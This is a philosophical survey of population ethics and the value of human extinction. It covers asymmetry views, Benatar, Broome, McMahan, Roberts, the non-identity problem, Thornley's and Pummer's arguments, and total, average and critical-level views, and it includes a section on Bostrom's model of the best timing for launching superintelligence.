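Neutrality implies that the last world is not better than the world with Ana alone. The last world is better than the middle one, because Ana and Ben are equally well off in it and the total is 10 instead of 7. So the middle world cannot be better than the world with Ana alone. Yet the only differences between those two worlds are that Ana is better off in the middle one, which is good, and that Ben exists, which is neutral, so this time Ben's existence has cancelled Ana's gain.

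Someone who accepts the asymmetry cannot say that survival is good because it adds happy lives, but it may be good for other reasons. People alive now might be happier if they expect others to finish what they have started. Frick argues that we should sustain humanity because humanity itself is valuable. But survival also adds billions of lives, and on this view adding a good life is neutral. Mogensen points out that this neutrality could offset whatever else makes survival good, even if every future life is well worth living. We might then have to conclude that extinction would be neither better nor worse than survival.

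### Benatar's argument about a single life

Benatar's pro-extinctionist view extends to all conscious life and relies on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody exists who misses out. Suppose Ben could have a life of bliss followed by a short period of mild suffering. On this view, avoiding the suffering is an advantage of never existing, and missing the bliss is not a disadvantage. Benatar concludes that it is better for Ben never to exist, and that the same is true of everyone, since every actual life contains some suffering.

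Many philosophers dispute Benatar's claims about absent pleasure and pain. Mogensen grants them but objects to the conclusion, which again depends on counting a bad thing plus a neutral thing as bad. Suppose Ben could have either of two lives, each with two periods. In the first life, his welfare is 1 in both periods, so he has mild pleasure throughout and never suffers. Benatar accepts that a life without any suffering would be no worse than never existing. In the second, his welfare is 5 and then −1, so he suffers a little but has far more happiness. The second life seems better for him than the first, and if so, it cannot be worse than never existing. To avoid this result, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it can ever be good for someone to go through pain for greater happiness later, as when a woman has a painful operation and then enjoys thirty healthy years.

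### Giving up neutrality, or giving up the arithmetic

Broome thinks greedy neutrality is absurd and gives up the principle of neutrality. Writing in 2005, he expected global warming to kill tens of millions of people over the coming centuries. It will also raise or lower the number of people ever born, because it will force mass migrations and because the dead will have no more children. The effect will probably be large, since each person added or lost also adds or removes a line of descendants. The more two populations differ, the more room there is for their values to be incommensurate. If the added or missing lives are greedily neutral, they will probably swallow up the badness of all those deaths, making global warming neither good nor bad. Much the same would apply to taxes and schools, because they too affect how many children people have.

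Broome concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of welfare. Adding a life above that level makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. On the total view the level is zero, but Broome's argument does not determine where it lies. Until we know, we cannot say whether the loss of all future people would make the world better or worse. According to Frick, Broome leans towards thinking it would make the world worse but has not endorsed that view.

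Some of the original intuition may still be true as a claim about what we must do, since a couple may be free to stay childless even if a happy child would make the world better. Broome thinks we might similarly be entitled to ignore the effects of climate policy on population, however good or bad they are.

Other philosophers, including Wlodek Rabinowicz, Frick and Jacob Nebel, think we can reasonably give up the decomposition principle instead. In *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) denies that greediness is an unacceptable feature of neutrality, and explains incommensurate value in terms of preferences. Two outcomes are incommensurate when it is permissible to prefer either. For example, one reasonable person might prefer the world with Ana alone at 5, and another might prefer the world with Ana and Ben at 4 each.

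Outside population ethics, incommensurate options often behave this way. Suppose a young man is choosing between nursing and pottery, and neither career would be better for him. The pottery school then raises its fees by twenty pounds. The higher fee is bad, and choosing pottery over nursing was neutral, but pottery has not become the worse choice. The decomposition principle gives the wrong answer here, and it may do so for populations too.

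That comparison makes a little greediness easy to accept, but it does less to answer Broome's worry about global warming, where the loss swallowed is the death of tens of millions of people. In that comparison, a rise in fees as large as a hundred thousand pounds would settle the matter in favour of nursing. Frick denies that populations of different sizes are always incommensurate, so he can say that some losses are too large for added lives to cancel. But he leaves open exactly when a larger population is better or worse than a smaller one, and we would need to know that before applying his view to extinction.

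By 2022 Frick had changed his mind about greediness. He now suggests that how two outcomes compare may depend on which other outcomes are available. For Ana and Ben, Mogensen reports these verdicts:

| Available outcomes | Frick's verdict |
|---|---|
| Ana alone at 5, or both at 4 | Ana alone is better |
| Ana at 5 and Ben at 1, or both at 4 | Both at 4 is better |
| Ana alone at 5, or Ana at 5 and Ben at 1 | Adding Ben is not worse |
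| All three | Adding Ben at 1 is worse than Ana alone |

Giving Ben a life at 1 is an injustice if he could have had 4, but not if nothing better was possible for him. Frick thinks that an injustice makes the world go worse, so the comparisons that made neutrality greedy can no longer be chained together. Ana's loss now counts, because the world where both have 4 is worse than the world with Ana alone when those are the only two options.

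Mogensen objects that these outcomes could come about naturally, without anyone choosing between them. In that case nobody treats Ben unjustly, and the original reasoning holds. Frick would then have to say that two people at 4 are worse than Ana alone if someone chooses that outcome, but not if it comes about naturally. But he says they are worse because everyone in the larger world is worse off than everyone in the smaller one, which is true in both cases.

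The new view also weakens the direct reply to Holtug. In the example with Carla, Mogensen combined a comparison of the last two worlds with a comparison of the first two. We cannot combine them this way if each comparison may change with the options available. So anyone who uses Frick's later view to protect Ana from greedy neutrality needs another explanation of why a few miserable descendants do not make extinction better.

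### What makes extinction seem so bad?

At best, most of these replies let defenders of the asymmetry say that extinction is neither better nor worse than survival. Many people, including McMahan, think that is far too weak. He considers human extinction the worst outcome that is practically possible, and he has tried to explain why.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, sets out McMahan's explanation, which begins with a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. Everyone can take a pill that gives them the best life they could have but makes them infertile. In Roberts's version, without the pill, each existing person has a welfare of 8, and a great many future people will each have 10. With it, each existing person has 10 and there are no future people. We have to imagine that nobody minds being part of the last generation, which Roberts admits is difficult. If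 we still think that taking the pill makes things worse, the reason cannot be that it harms existing people, because it makes them better off. McMahan infers that the explanation must refer to the people who could have had good lives and now never will.

McMahan thinks these people matter for their own sakes, not only for what they add to the world's total welfare. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024), he calls a good life a *noncomparative benefit* to the person who lives it, meaning that it is good for her but not better for her than never existing. He now rejects the asymmetry's claim that we have no reason to create happy people.

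McMahan ranks our competing reasons, from strongest to weakest, as the reason not to harm people who will exist anyway, the reason not to create people who would suffer equally serious harms, the reason to benefit people who will exist anyway, and the reason to create people who would enjoy equal benefits. This ranking keeps a milder asymmetry in which misery counts for more than happiness, but enough happy lives can outweigh a few miserable ones. Holtug's last survivors would then have a good reason to repopulate the Earth.

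Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, even if they never become actual, and that a good life benefits whoever lives it. She thinks his explanation is incomplete, because a person can matter without every loss that person might suffer mattering. She proposes the *loss distinction thesis*: a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists, at some time, in that outcome. If we create a wretched child, the child exists, so their suffering counts against what we did. If we fail to create a happy child, the child misses a good life, but only in a world where they never exist, so the loss does not count against what we did.

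This thesis fits all three points on which Roberts and McMahan agree, and it supports the full asymmetry, so McMahan has to rule it out. He cannot simply appeal to the badness of extinction, because that is what he set out to explain.

He argues that the two halves of the asymmetry cannot be separated. A miserable child and a happy child both matter for their own sakes, and both have a great deal at stake in whether they come to exist. If that gives us a reason not to create the miserable child, it should also give us a reason to create the happy one. Roberts replies that the cases are not fully parallel, because the miserable child exists in the world where it suffers, while the happy child does not exist in the world where it misses out. On her thesis, only the miserable child's loss counts.

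McMahan's other argument concerns a distant planet that we could fill with people. We can be statistically certain that most of them will have good lives and a smaller number will have bad ones. If the good lives count for nothing, it seems we must leave the planet empty. This is Holtug's problem again. Roberts agrees that forbidding us to settle the planet would be implausible, but she tries to show that settling it is permissible without counting the happy lives in its favour.

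She argues that each possible settler is far more likely to do well than badly. Suppose a child will have a welfare of zero for its whole life unless it receives a treatment that would very probably make its life wonderful but has a small chance of making it miserable. A parent may take that gamble for the child's sake, and we may similarly take it for each settler.

The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the parent can reasonably hope that nobody will end up miserable, whereas whoever settles the planet knows that some people will. Those people could complain that they got the bad lives while others got the good ones. Roberts also concedes that the settled world is worse than the empty one, even though we are permitted to bring it about. She therefore accepts something very close to Holtug's conclusion about which outcome is better, and avoids only the further claim that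 we must act on it.

Roberts's criticism of McMahan holds despite these doubts, because it requires only that her loss distinction thesis be credible. But McMahan can keep his view of extinction even though one explanation of it has a gap. Anyone who finds it easier to reject Roberts's thesis than to believe that Glover's pill does no harm can reasonably reject the thesis.

McMahan sees a different difficulty in his own view. If our reason to create happy people is weak, our reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many of us believe. But if it is strong, couples will often have a duty to have children, which few people accept. One way out would be to say that a weak reason becomes very strong when multiplied by trillions of possible people. But Roberts worries that if extinction is the worst thing that could happen, we might have to make existing people's lives much worse to prevent it.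 Trillions of possible lives might outweigh even the poverty of eight billion people.

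## When our choice settles who will exist

The examples so far were mostly about whether to add someone to the world. Our larger choices usually replace one set of future people with another, which makes it hard to say whom a bad choice harms.

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, adapts a case from Parfit in which we can either keep emitting carbon as we do now or cut our emissions. Cutting them would leave each of the eight billion people alive now slightly worse off, but the trillions who live two centuries from now and later would be much better off than the different people who would otherwise have lived. The cuts would change which jobs people take and which partners they meet, and even couples who would have met anyway would conceive their children at different moments. These differences would multiply until nobody alive in two hundred years would have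 existed under the other policy.

Suppose we don't cut emissions, and a woman born in 2230 has a hard life in an overheated city, though one still worth living. She cannot complain that we made her worse off, because if we had cut emissions she would never have been born. The same is true of everyone she knows, and people alive today benefit from not cutting emissions. Yet it seems clear that we ought to have cut them. The *non-identity problem* is the difficulty of saying whom an act harms when the same act determines who will exist.

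### A damaged planet and its later inhabitants

The problem is worse if another species succeeds us. Suppose humans die out after heating the Earth and killing off much of its wildlife, and the raccoon civilisation arises in a harsher world than it might have had. The climate affects which raccoons survive the winter and which of them mate, so within a few generations our emissions have changed which individual raccoons exist. Over millions of years, they also change which lineages die out and which evolve high intelligence. On a cooler Earth, descendants of crows might have built the cities instead, or no species might have built any.

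Almost anything we do to the climate or to wildlife therefore changes which species become intelligent and which individuals are born. If the raccoon civilisation's members have lives worth living, we seem to have harmed none of them, because they would not exist without the damage we did. It may also be hard to say whether the crows' descendants would have lived better, since the two species might enjoy and suffer from very different things.

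Some damage does have victims. Suppose we bury poisonous waste in a weak container instead of a strong one, and the choice of container affects nothing until the weak one leaks. The same creatures would exist and drink the water either way, so the leak harms them. Creatures whose lives are worse than nothing could also complain that we caused them to exist.

### Narrow and wide views

On person-affecting views, we may, but need not, create people who would have good lives, other things equal. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, sorts these views by what they imply when our only options are to create Amy, whose welfare would be 1, or Bobby, whose welfare would be 100. *Narrow* views permit us to create Amy, while *wide* views require us to create Bobby.

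Narrow views rest on the idea that nobody could complain if we chose Amy, since she would have a life worth living and Bobby would never exist. Wide views treat the choice more like deciding how well one person's life will go, when that person will exist either way. The woman in Hare's example thinks this way about *her child*, whoever that turns out to be.

Philosophers long thought the most serious objection to person-affecting views was that they permit us to create Amy. But a growing number, including Spencer, now accept this implication. Thornley therefore looks for a verdict they will find harder to accept, and for a separate problem with wide views.

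### Adding a third option

Thornley's problem for narrow views is a case called Expanded Non-Identity, in which we can also create both people:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Create Amy alone | 1 | Never exists |
| Create Bobby alone | Never exists | 100 |
| Create both | 10 | 10 |

When only the first two options are available, a narrow view permits either. Once we can create both, it has to say something implausible.

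If the view still permits us to create Amy alone, it permits us to leave her with 1 when she could have had 10, even though the only other effect of helping her would have been that Bobby had a good life too. Someone might reply that creating both harms Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley answers that this is a reason to create Bobby alone, not Amy alone, since Bobby also gets nothing if we create only Amy.

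Suppose instead that it permits us to create both. We may then reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add Amy, whose life will be mediocre, also at 10. Critics often accuse the total view of being too willing to make people worse off in order to add others, but even the total view forbids this, because total welfare falls from 100 to 20. Parents who could have stayed childless still ought not to neglect their child, so it is not enough for a defender to reply that Bobby's existence was optional because we could have created Amy alone.

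The remaining possibility is that we must create Bobby alone. In that case, the chance to create both makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is wrong. Thornley compares this to an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry. When the waiter then said there was also cherry, Morgenbesser switched to blueberry.

This is probably the best answer for a narrow view, because new options can make old ones wrong in ordinary life too. In one of Pummer's cases, you can save Albert by making a great sacrifice, and you may reasonably refuse. If the same sacrifice would save both Albert and Betty, it is wrong to make it and save only Albert. However, you may save both, whereas on this answer it is wrong to create both Amy and Bobby.

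A narrow theorist can add that Amy has a complaint if we create her at 1 when she could have had 10. But on this view we must respond to her complaint by not creating her, which does her no good. Thornley also warns that such complaints could make it wrong to have twins. Parents can usually make one twin slightly better off by making the other worse off, so however they divide their attention, at least one twin could have been better off. If these complaints count against having the twins and the twins' happiness doesn't count in favor, the parents ought to have neither.

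### Making the choice in two steps

Wide views avoid this problem because they require us to create Bobby from the start. Thornley's objection to them, called Two-Shot Non-Identity, involves two separate decisions. We first decide whether to create Amy at 1, and later decide whether to create Bobby at 100. Person-affecting views leave each decision up to us when it is taken separately. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as if we had chosen Amy over Bobby, which wide views forbid.

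Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from being created. Suppose a wide view permits us to pull the left lever and then the right. If someone ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither, then on that view pulling both becomes wrong. It is hard to believe that tying the levers together could make this difference.

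The philosopher Olle Risberg suggested in reply that the rope matters because it takes away the options of creating both people or neither. Thornley answers with a case in which we have four buttons, which create Amy, Bobby, both, or neither. Risberg's suggestion implies that we may press the button for Amy alone. People who hold wide views because they think it wrong to create the worse-off person will not want to accept that.

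Suppose instead that a wide view forbids the two-step sequence. Then whether a woman may or must have a child now depends on what she did long ago, although person-affecting views were supposed to leave that decision to her. If she had a child thirty years ago whose life was only just worth living, and she could now have a much happier one, she does wrong unless she has the second child. If she once declined to have a child who would have been extremely happy, she may not now have one who would be merely very happy.

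A wide view could also make the verdict depend on what she foresaw or intended. Thornley argues that no version avoids both problems. If tying the levers makes no moral difference, then pulling both is wrong even when they are not tied, so anyone who has pulled the left lever must not pull the right one. If past choices make no moral difference either, nobody may pull the right lever. We would then be required to create Bobby, which every person-affecting view denies.

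The most promising reply is that past choices often matter. If you promised to feed a neighbour's cat, you have to feed it. Thornley accepts that the past can matter, but asks for whose sake it matters here. A broken promise lets the neighbour down. But Amy already exists and gains nothing if we create Bobby, and Bobby's life would be the same whatever we did earlier. That question is awkward for anyone drawn to person-affecting views by the idea that moral reasons must be for somebody's sake.

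Thornley concludes that we are required to create people who would have good lives, other things equal. They seldom are, since having a child demands a great deal of parents, but many people will still find the conclusion harder to believe than some of the verdicts it is meant to replace. *Common sense cases where hypothetical future people matter* suggests another way to resist the argument. Supporters of person-affecting views may not be trying to say what is best for new beings, and may simply have decided that other things come first. That might satisfy someone who plans to create nobody, but it gives little help to a government whose energy policy will determine which people exist.

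### When one person becomes two

Person-affecting views appeal to many people because they avoid the demands of impersonal views such as the total view, which can require us to create happy people instead of helping people who already exist. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that most of this advantage disappears once we consider people who can split.

The argument builds on one of Parfit's thought experiments. Surgeons divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness continues into each of them. Without the operation, Anna would have a life of 80. With it, she has 70 before the split, and then Lefty and Righty have 100 each.

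Defenders of a person-affecting view must decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose happiness gives us no reason to operate. If they are, the view implies that we should, or at least may, leave Anna as she is. But the operation seems good for Anna. If only Lefty had survived, Anna would have survived the operation and gone on to a wonderful life, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could make the operation a failure for her. The view would therefore allow us to refuse an operation that is better for Anna and good for everyone else involved.

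Counting only one of them as extra would be arbitrary, because the two halves of the brain may be exactly alike. We might try counting each at half value, but Thornley has a case against that too:

| | Before the split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operation | 80 (whole life) | Never exists | Never exists |
| Unequal split | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Equal split | 10 | 60 | 60 |

The unequal split seems better for Anna than no operation, because 10 followed by Lefty's 90 already comes to 100, and without the operation she would have 80. The equal split seems better still, since Righty gains 50 and Lefty loses only 30. So the equal split should also be better for Anna than no operation. But if what Lefty and Righty each get counts at half value, the equal split comes to only 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than 80.

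That leaves the option of counting both in full, as people who continue Anna's life. But if we must maximise the total welfare of everyone who counts, we may have to split people with wonderful lives into a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. We may also have to split a happy person instead of relieving a stranger's pain. If humans reproduced by splitting, as amoebae do, we might have to give up nearly everything good in our own lives to raise the chance that our offshoots have a long future, even by less than one in a million.

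One reply is that the problem comes from adding up welfare, or from requiring that we always do what is best. Thornley points out that supporters of impersonal views can drop those assumptions too. A better reply is that splitting benefits the person who splits, so our sacrifice for our offshoots would be more like saving for old age than giving to strangers. Thornley admits having no further argument about that case beyond a sense that the sacrifice is too great and the chance of a reward too small. The stranger left in pain is a stronger example, but any view that adds up welfare can imply that we should give a happy person a large benefit instead of relieving someone else's smaller pain, even if nobody splits.

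### Suffering in lives worth living

Pummer tries to solve the non-identity problem without requiring anyone to create happy people. The proposal starts from the fact that someone can complain about the suffering in her life even if she is glad to be alive. This gives us a *requiring reason* not to create her, which can make creating her wrong. Her happiness gives us only a *permitting reason*, which can make creating her acceptable but never obligatory.

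Suppose Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her happiness is enough to justify creating her, but we are also permitted to create nobody. Now suppose we could instead create Bobby, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. Amy's happiness no longer justifies her suffering, because we could have had as much happiness without it. It would therefore be wrong to create Amy, though we would still be permitted to create nobody.

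The woman born in 2230 can now complain about the heat and illness in her life, even though she would not have existed without our emissions. If the creatures who inherit a damaged Earth suffer more than those who would have inherited a healthier one, the same reasoning counts against damaging it, whatever their species.

The proposal is less convincing when two lives differ only in happiness. If Amy would have forty years of happiness, Bobby would have sixty, and neither would ever suffer, Pummer thinks it is permissible to create either. People who disagree may be failing to imagine a life without even boredom or disappointment. They might also say that anyone with less than, say, fifty happy years has a complaint. In reply, Pummer imagines that opening your fridge to get some watermelon would bring into existence a creature that lives for one contented day and dies peacefully. If falling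 short of a standard gave the creature a serious complaint, you would have to leave the fridge shut to avoid creating it.

Pummer gives a different verdict if Amy and Bobby would each also suffer for six months. Happiness can then *silence* suffering, that is, weaken the reason the suffering gives us. Bobby's extra twenty years silence much of his suffering, so it becomes wrong to create Amy. This is odd, because we were free to create either person until we added the same suffering to both lives. The proposal also seems to face Thornley's objection to narrow views. If nobody suffers in Expanded Non-Identity, Pummer's principles apparently forbid creating Amy alone when we can create both, although they permit it when we can't.

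On Pummer's view, we have strong reasons to tackle climate change and prevent some kinds of civilisational collapse, but the happiness of future people puts us under no moral pressure to avoid extinction.

### Deciding only for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, given that it might cure ageing or kill everyone. He considers only the interests of people alive today and sets aside the welfare of artificial minds. His analysis shows how much the answer can depend on leaving out future people.

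In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Because the model compares averages, a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people would also count as an improvement, provided the rest lived for 1,400 years.

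Bostrom goes on to ask how long we should wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are his results if the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year:

| Risk if we launch today | Best delay | Best delay if later years of life count 3% less per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

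In the middle column, whenever waiting is worthwhile, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. After that, another year's delay would harm existing people more, through ordinary deaths, than the added safety would help them. Some of Bostrom's further models allow for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives and for faster safety progress once the system exists. In many of these, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says that the analysis does not by itself imply any policy.

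The answer changes greatly if we count people who are not yet born. In Bostrom's model, the only loss from extinction is the remaining years of the eight billion people now alive. Thornley describes a possible future with a hundred quadrillion lives. If extinction would prevent that future, reducing the risk by one percentage point saves a quadrillion lives on average, about 125,000 times the number of people now alive. Someone who gives those lives full weight could favour waiting a century for that reduction, even if everyone alive today died of old age in the meantime, as long as the delay added no other extinction risks. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best from an impersonal perspective, but he left that perspective out of the new paper. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, writes that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential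 risk.

The paper also leaves out more than many person-affecting views do. It gives no weight to a girl who will be born next year whatever we decide about AI, although she would lose as much as her older brother if a launch failed when she was nine. Pummer's principles would also count any suffering the decision caused people born later.

Readers raised other objections in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. One pointed out that a launch could lead to something worse than everyone dying, for example if a few powerful people used the AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such outcomes would lower the risk worth taking. Others suggested pursuing long life through medical research or by freezing people for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer delay, but noted that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen and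 that research on ageing has been slow.

Another commenter, on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on remote chances of immortality. Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and healthy lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting stance as only one element of a more plausible view. He added that parents' concern for their children is a reason to wait, while children's concern for their parents is a reason to hurry. He thought that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. But people alive today have that wish, so an analysis of their interests could include it without giving any weight to people who may never exist.

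## Total, average and critical-level views of the future

Once we count people who are not yet born, we have to decide how their lives affect the value of an outcome. Suppose 100 people have lived so far. If humanity survives, another 1,000 will live, each with a lifetime welfare of 5. If it dies out, nobody else will live. Four well-known axiologies rank these outcomes only by how many people ever live and how well off they are, but differ on whether survival is better.

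Let T be the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare and n the number of people who ever live:

| View | Value of a population |
|---|---|
| Total | T |
| Critical-level | T − (c × n) |
| Average | T ÷ n |
| Variable-value | (T ÷ n) × g(n) |

In the second row, c is the critical level, the single neutral level of welfare that Broome argued for. On the total view, c is zero. In the last row, g(n) rises more and more slowly as the population grows and never passes a ceiling, so extra people matter a great deal when few have lived but hardly at all when very many have.

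The next table applies these formulas to the example, with a critical level of 6 and two versions of g(n), one that levels off slowly and one that levels off quickly. Each cell gives the value if humanity dies out, then the value if it survives.

| View | First 100 lives averaged 4 | First 100 lives averaged 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 400 → 5,400 | 700 → 5,700 |
| Critical-level, c = 6 | −200 → −1,200 | 100 → −900 |
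| Average | 4 → 4.9 | 7 → 5.2 |
| Variable-value, g(n) = n ÷ (n + 1,000) | 0.4 → 2.6 | 0.6 → 2.7 |
| Variable-value, g(n) = n ÷ (n + 10) | 3.6 → 4.9 | 6.4 → 5.1 |

Survival gains 5,000 on the total view and loses 1,000 on the critical-level view, however well the first 100 people lived. A critical level of 6 is strangely high if 5 stands for a very good life, and with a level of 1, survival would gain 4,000. So whether survival is good at all can depend on the critical level, which Broome's argument does not determine.

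On the average view, the same 1,000 lives make the world better if the first 100 people averaged 4 and worse if they averaged 7. Variable-value views can imply the same in both cases, but only if increases in population size stop adding value early enough. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. On the average view it is relevant, because the happier the ancient Egyptians were, the happier our children have to be to raise the average.

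### How many lives are at stake

Estimates of the actual future population are much larger. Sagan's estimate for the next ten million years was 500 trillion people. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) reach 10¹⁷, or a hundred quadrillion, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* by assuming that Earth supports ten billion people at any time for a billion years, and that each lives for a century. Higher figures usually assume that our descendants settle space and create digital minds. On those assumptions, Bostrom estimated in 2013 that a civilisation could support 10⁵² lives, each with a hundred years of human-like experience.

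That is an estimate of what is possible, not a forecast. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) cites an *expected* number of 10²⁸ future people, an average over possible futures weighted by their probability. All such figures depend on future birth rates. If each generation were a fifth smaller than the one before, only about 32 billion people would ever be born after today's eight billion, however long the species lasted. Alexandrie and Maya Eden used population models to examine the long-run case for preventing extinction, and they also conclude that it relies on an assumption about global population.

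On the total view, we multiply the number of future people by their average welfare. If 10¹⁷ people average 5, survival is worth far more than anything we could do for people alive now, but if they average −1, survival is a disaster on the same scale. On a critical-level view, we multiply the number of people by their average welfare minus the critical level c, so a huge population with fairly good lives can also be a disaster if its average is below c.

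The number of people seems to matter much less on the average view. A thousand more people at 5 raised the average from 4 to 4.9, and a trillion more would raise it only to just under 5. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or add new people at 1.5. Adding people is better on the total view once we can add about seven billion, but on the average view it is better to raise the existing people to 2, no matter how many we could add.

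### Minds we can never affect

So far the example has counted only humans. If animals have welfare, they belong in the average too, and so do any aliens. About a hundred billion humans have ever lived. To estimate the number of past mammals, Tarsney and Thomas suppose that at least a hundred billion were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

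If we weight each mammal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a person, the weighted total is still about 10¹³, a thousand times the number of people alive now. Aliens could be far more numerous. The universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if life arises in many places, about 99 per cent of it is beyond our influence.

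These beings form a *background population*, which will be the same size and equally well off whatever we do. Let N be its size and b its average welfare. If we add m people whose average welfare is w, the overall average changes as follows:

- Before: b
- After: (N × b + m × w) ÷ (N + m)
- Gain: m × (w − b) ÷ (N + m)

If N is vastly larger than m, then N + m is almost equal to N, so the gain is almost exactly m × (w − b) ÷ N. The numerator, m × (w − b), is the value of the new people on a critical-level view with critical level b. Dividing by N shrinks every option's gain by the same factor, so it does not affect which option is best. With a large enough background population, the average view therefore agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background average.

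Tarsney and Thomas also prove this for variable-value views. Once the population is enormous, g(n) is so close to its ceiling that adding people barely changes it, and only the average matters. The size of the background population required depends on how quickly g(n) levels off, so no single threshold works for all these views.

The number of future people now matters on the average view too. With 100 past lives at welfare level 4, doubling the number of future lives at level 5 from 1,000 to 2,000 increases the gain in the average only from 0.91 to 0.95. With a million past lives at level 4, the same change doubles the gain, from about 0.001 to about 0.002. These last two gains are tiny, but so is the gain from helping people who are already alive, because it is also averaged over everyone who ever lives.

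Tarsney and Thomas work out how much the living should sacrifice for survival in one case. Ten billion people are alive, each with a welfare of 1. There is a 50 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives with an average welfare of 2. The background averages zero. Their results imply that it would be worth everyone alive giving up 1 per cent of their welfare to reduce the risk by these amounts:

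| Size of background | Average view | Critical-level view, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 billion |
| 10¹³ | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 billion |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 2 billion |

In the middle row, the importance of survival on the average view depends mostly on the number of past minds. Doubling the number of past mammals would make survival about twice as important, while doubling the number of future people would make little difference.

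We know very little about how well off the background population is. Most animals are small and die young, so Tarsney and Thomas think average animal welfare is probably close to zero and may be negative. If advanced alien civilisations make up most of the background, the average could be almost anything.

If average welfare were negative, the average view would imply that adding people whose lives are not worth living improves the world, as long as their lives are less bad than the average. Mogensen notes that human survival could then count as desirable even if the lives it led to were, on average, not worth living. Parfit imagined a world where tyrants make most people's lives far worse than nothing, and would make any new children suffer slightly less. On the average view, it would be better to have the children. Most population ethicists find this extremely implausible. But when Mogensen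 and colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete populations, the participants tended to judge it good to add miserable people if that raised the average, though they tended to call it bad when asked in the abstract.

A defender of the average view could count only beings whom our choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that two people who both accept this rule and know all the facts can end up with an outcome that both think is worse than another they could have had. Suppose that a planner in 2100 must create either a person with a welfare of 0 who dies before 2200 or a person with a welfare of −1 who lives past 2200. A planner in 2200 must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. Each planner wants the highest average among those who live from their own time onwards.

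If the first planner creates the person at 0, the second planner ignores that person and creates the one person at 6. The first planner counts both, so the average is 3. If the first planner creates the person at −1, the second planner must count that person and does better by creating three people at 5. The first planner's average is then 3.5, so the first planner creates the person at −1. Yet both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5, which averages 3.75 for the first planner and 5 for the second.

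The restriction may not remove the background anyway. Most of our choices will have little effect on how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century, even if they change which animals are born. On a conservative estimate, that leaves 10¹² mammals in the background.

### What each view costs

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that however many people have excellent lives, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. For example, 1,000 people at welfare level 5 have a total of 5,000, while 600,000 people at level 0.01 have a total of 6,000. Parfit described a life barely worth living as one without suffering, in which people have only "muzak and potatoes".

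Mogensen argues that human extinction itself may involve this kind of trade-off. Humans take land and food from wild animals, and the populations of land vertebrate species have shrunk by an average of 28 per cent in about forty years. If most wild animals have lives that are barely worth living, and enough of them would take our place, the total view could favour a world without us. But it might not, because only our descendants could protect life on Earth from the brightening Sun about a billion years from now. It is also very hard to tell how well wild animals live.

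The *lexical total view* modifies the total view to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Each life gets two numbers, one for deep goods such as autonomy and understanding and one for minor pleasures and pains. We add up each kind separately, compare the totals for deep goods, and use the minor ones only to break ties. On this view, no number of lives with only minor pleasures, such as muzak and potatoes, is better than a thousand lives rich in deep goods.

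A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion more simply. With c at 6, a life at 0.01 counts as a loss of 5.99, so adding 600,000 of them makes the world much worse. But critical-level views imply the *sadistic conclusion*, that adding people with lives not worth living can be better than adding people with lives worth living. The 1,000 future people at 5 make the world worse by 1,000, while one person at −5, whose life is near-constant torment, makes it worse by only 11. Lowering the critical level does not solve the problem. With c at 1, that tormented life counts for −6, while 1,000 lives at 0.9 together count for −100.

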